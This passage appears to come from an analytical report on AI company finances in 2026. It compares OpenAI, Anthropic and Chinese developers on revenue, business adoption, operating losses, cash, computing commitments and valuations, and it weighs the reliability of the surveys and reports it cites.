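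Chinese developers compete with OpenAI much more on usage and price than on revenue. You and Bye report that every model developer other than OpenAI and Anthropic had a revenue run rate below $1 billion when it last gave a figure, in late 2025 or 2026. This group includes companies that mainly make models, such as Z.ai, but not Alibaba, which has many other businesses. A run rate of $1 billion is 2% of OpenAI's.

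The comparison looks different by usage, as developers on OpenCode used one-fifth as many GLM 5.3 tokens as Luna tokens. But when customers download a Chinese company's open-weight model and run it on their own computers, the company earns nothing and no usage tracker counts the tokens.

The Chinese laboratories can still reduce OpenAI's revenue without earning much themselves. If a customer moves $1 million of work to a model at a quarter of the price, OpenAI loses $1 million and the rival gains $250,000. If the customer instead uses the rival's offer to negotiate a discount from OpenAI, OpenAI loses revenue and the rival gains none.

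### Which company do businesses choose?

Independent data on business adoption only partly match the revenue ranking. Some of the difference is because adoption data measure how many companies use a product, not how much those companies spend.

Ramp, which provides company payment cards, tracks how many of its tens of thousands of American business customers pay for each AI developer's products. In early 2026, more of them paid OpenAI than Anthropic, but Anthropic was gaining quickly. OpenAI was also still ahead in revenue in the first quarter. But many of Ramp's customers are start-ups and technology companies, so its figures may not represent American business as a whole. A company that buys Claude through Amazon may also be recorded as a customer of Amazon rather than Anthropic, which would make Anthropic look less popular than it is.

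The investment site inter.capital says "independent" surveys found that Anthropic's Claude handles 42% to 54% of companies' AI coding work, against about 21% for OpenAI. It doesn't name the surveys, but the figures match two that the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures published in 2025, of about 150 and 500 business decision-makers. If those are the source, they aren't independent, because Menlo is a major investor in Anthropic. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, surveyed technology chiefs at 100 large companies and found that more of the companies used OpenAI's models than any rival's.

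Both surveys could be accurate. A company that gives all its employees ChatGPT and its programmers Claude Code is a customer of both OpenAI and Anthropic, and may spend more on Claude Code. But the investors chose different questions, and each emphasised the answers that favoured the company it had invested in.

OpenRouter's data show which models developers use each week, which helps in spotting sudden changes. But they are a poor measure of business adoption, because large companies usually buy directly from the company that makes the model or through a cloud provider. Counting tokens also favours cheap models.

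By the companies' own customer numbers, OpenAI sells to a very large number of businesses while Anthropic earns more from heavy users, which helps to reconcile the evidence. OpenAI had more than two million business customers in August and an enterprise run rate of at least $20 billion, or around $10,000 a year per customer. Rijo reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, and about 250 who brought in more than $10 million.

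Those heavy users have increased their spending quickly. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means customers it already had a year earlier now spend about nine times as much in total. The growth could reverse just as quickly, because customers who pay by use can cut back without cancelling. Insiders blamed OpenAI's stall in the autumn on customers not raising their spending, which shows how much a company can depend on such increases.

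### What the growth costs

Reporting revenue gross or net doesn't change operating losses, because gross reporting adds the cloud provider's share to both revenue and costs. Losses are therefore easier to compare than revenue, although reports give two different figures for OpenAI's.

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.1 billion in the second quarter and $10.9 billion in the third, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. These figures exclude employees' stock-based pay, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter. Including it gives the $13.5 billion loss that other outlets reported.

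Between the two quarters, OpenAI's adjusted loss fell from about $1.50 for every dollar of revenue to $1.09. But adjusted costs rose by about $4.1 billion, while revenue rose by only about $3.3 billion.

Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $2.5 billion in the third quarter, excluding share pay and charitable charges. Its revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter, but its adjusted costs rose by about $5.1 billion. Nolan reports that its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, mainly because it had to rent computers at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion in the quarter on such short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its long contracts. Its unadjusted loss of $567 million includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations.

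Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion in the third quarter was mostly an accounting charge, taken because its convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) had become more valuable. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) probably refers to a loss in 2025, because Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was only $693 million. If so, Anthropic went from heavy losses to roughly breaking even in less than a year.

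OpenAI's costs are higher partly because it serves about 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom pay nothing, and each question they ask uses computing power. Advertising may eventually cover the cost of that computing, but its run rate was only about $3 billion in early December. Both companies also spend heavily on training future models, so a loss today doesn't prove that selling the current ones is unprofitable.

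### Cash, computing and valuations

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow | expects to use $45 billion in 2026 | generated about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026 |
| Available money | $130 billion on its balance sheet in December | $146.6 billion at the end of September, including a credit line |
| Computing commitments | about $1.4 trillion over eight years, as of November 2025 | about $900 billion, as of November 2026 |
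| Last completed valuation | $852 billion, from investors in March | $1.5 trillion, at its listing in November |

Anthropic collected $3.93 billion from its operations in six months and spent only $482 million on equipment and buildings, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The Information reported OpenAI's forecast, and a source familiar with OpenAI's finances gave Forlini the $130 billion figure. If all $130 billion is available cash, it would last OpenAI just under three years at this year's rate of spending.

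In early 2026, Anthropic was funding its growth from sales, while OpenAI was funding much of its growth with investors' money. Anthropic may not be able to keep relying on sales, because it has committed to buying so much computing power. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), these commitments reached $900.9 billion in November, and Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. Spread evenly, that is about $106 billion a year, compared with its current run rate of $81 billion. If Anthropic's revenue stalled as OpenAI's did, its sales would not cover these bills.

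Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the $630 billion in contracts listed in its first filing. Its customers haven't committed for as long, and Kahn (2026) warns in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they "can walk at any time". Some of Anthropic's own commitments are more flexible. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) notes in *Anthropic, First Read* that its agreements with SpaceX have a 90-day notice period.

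OpenAI's commitments are harder to assess. Altman's figure of $1.4 trillion is a year old and comes from a public post, not from accounts. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect it to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. The two numbers cover different periods and may include different things, so neither should be compared directly with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's listing has made it easier for the company to pay for its plans. Landymore reports that the listing raised $81 billion and calls it the biggest stock market debut ever. The final share price was probably higher than Anthropic first proposed. In *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78, with up to 124 million more for the banks to buy. Selling all of them at $78 would have raised only $74 billion.

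By 4 December, Anthropic's shares were trading 45% above the listing price, Forlini reports, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion, or about 27 times the company's October run rate. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, or 25 times its run rate, according to Constantin.

Investors would thus be paying nearly as much for a dollar of OpenAI's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's, despite the difference in losses. But OpenAI was still struggling to complete the round in early December, even after lowering both the valuation and the amount it wanted to raise. Its last completed round valued it at 17 times its current run rate.
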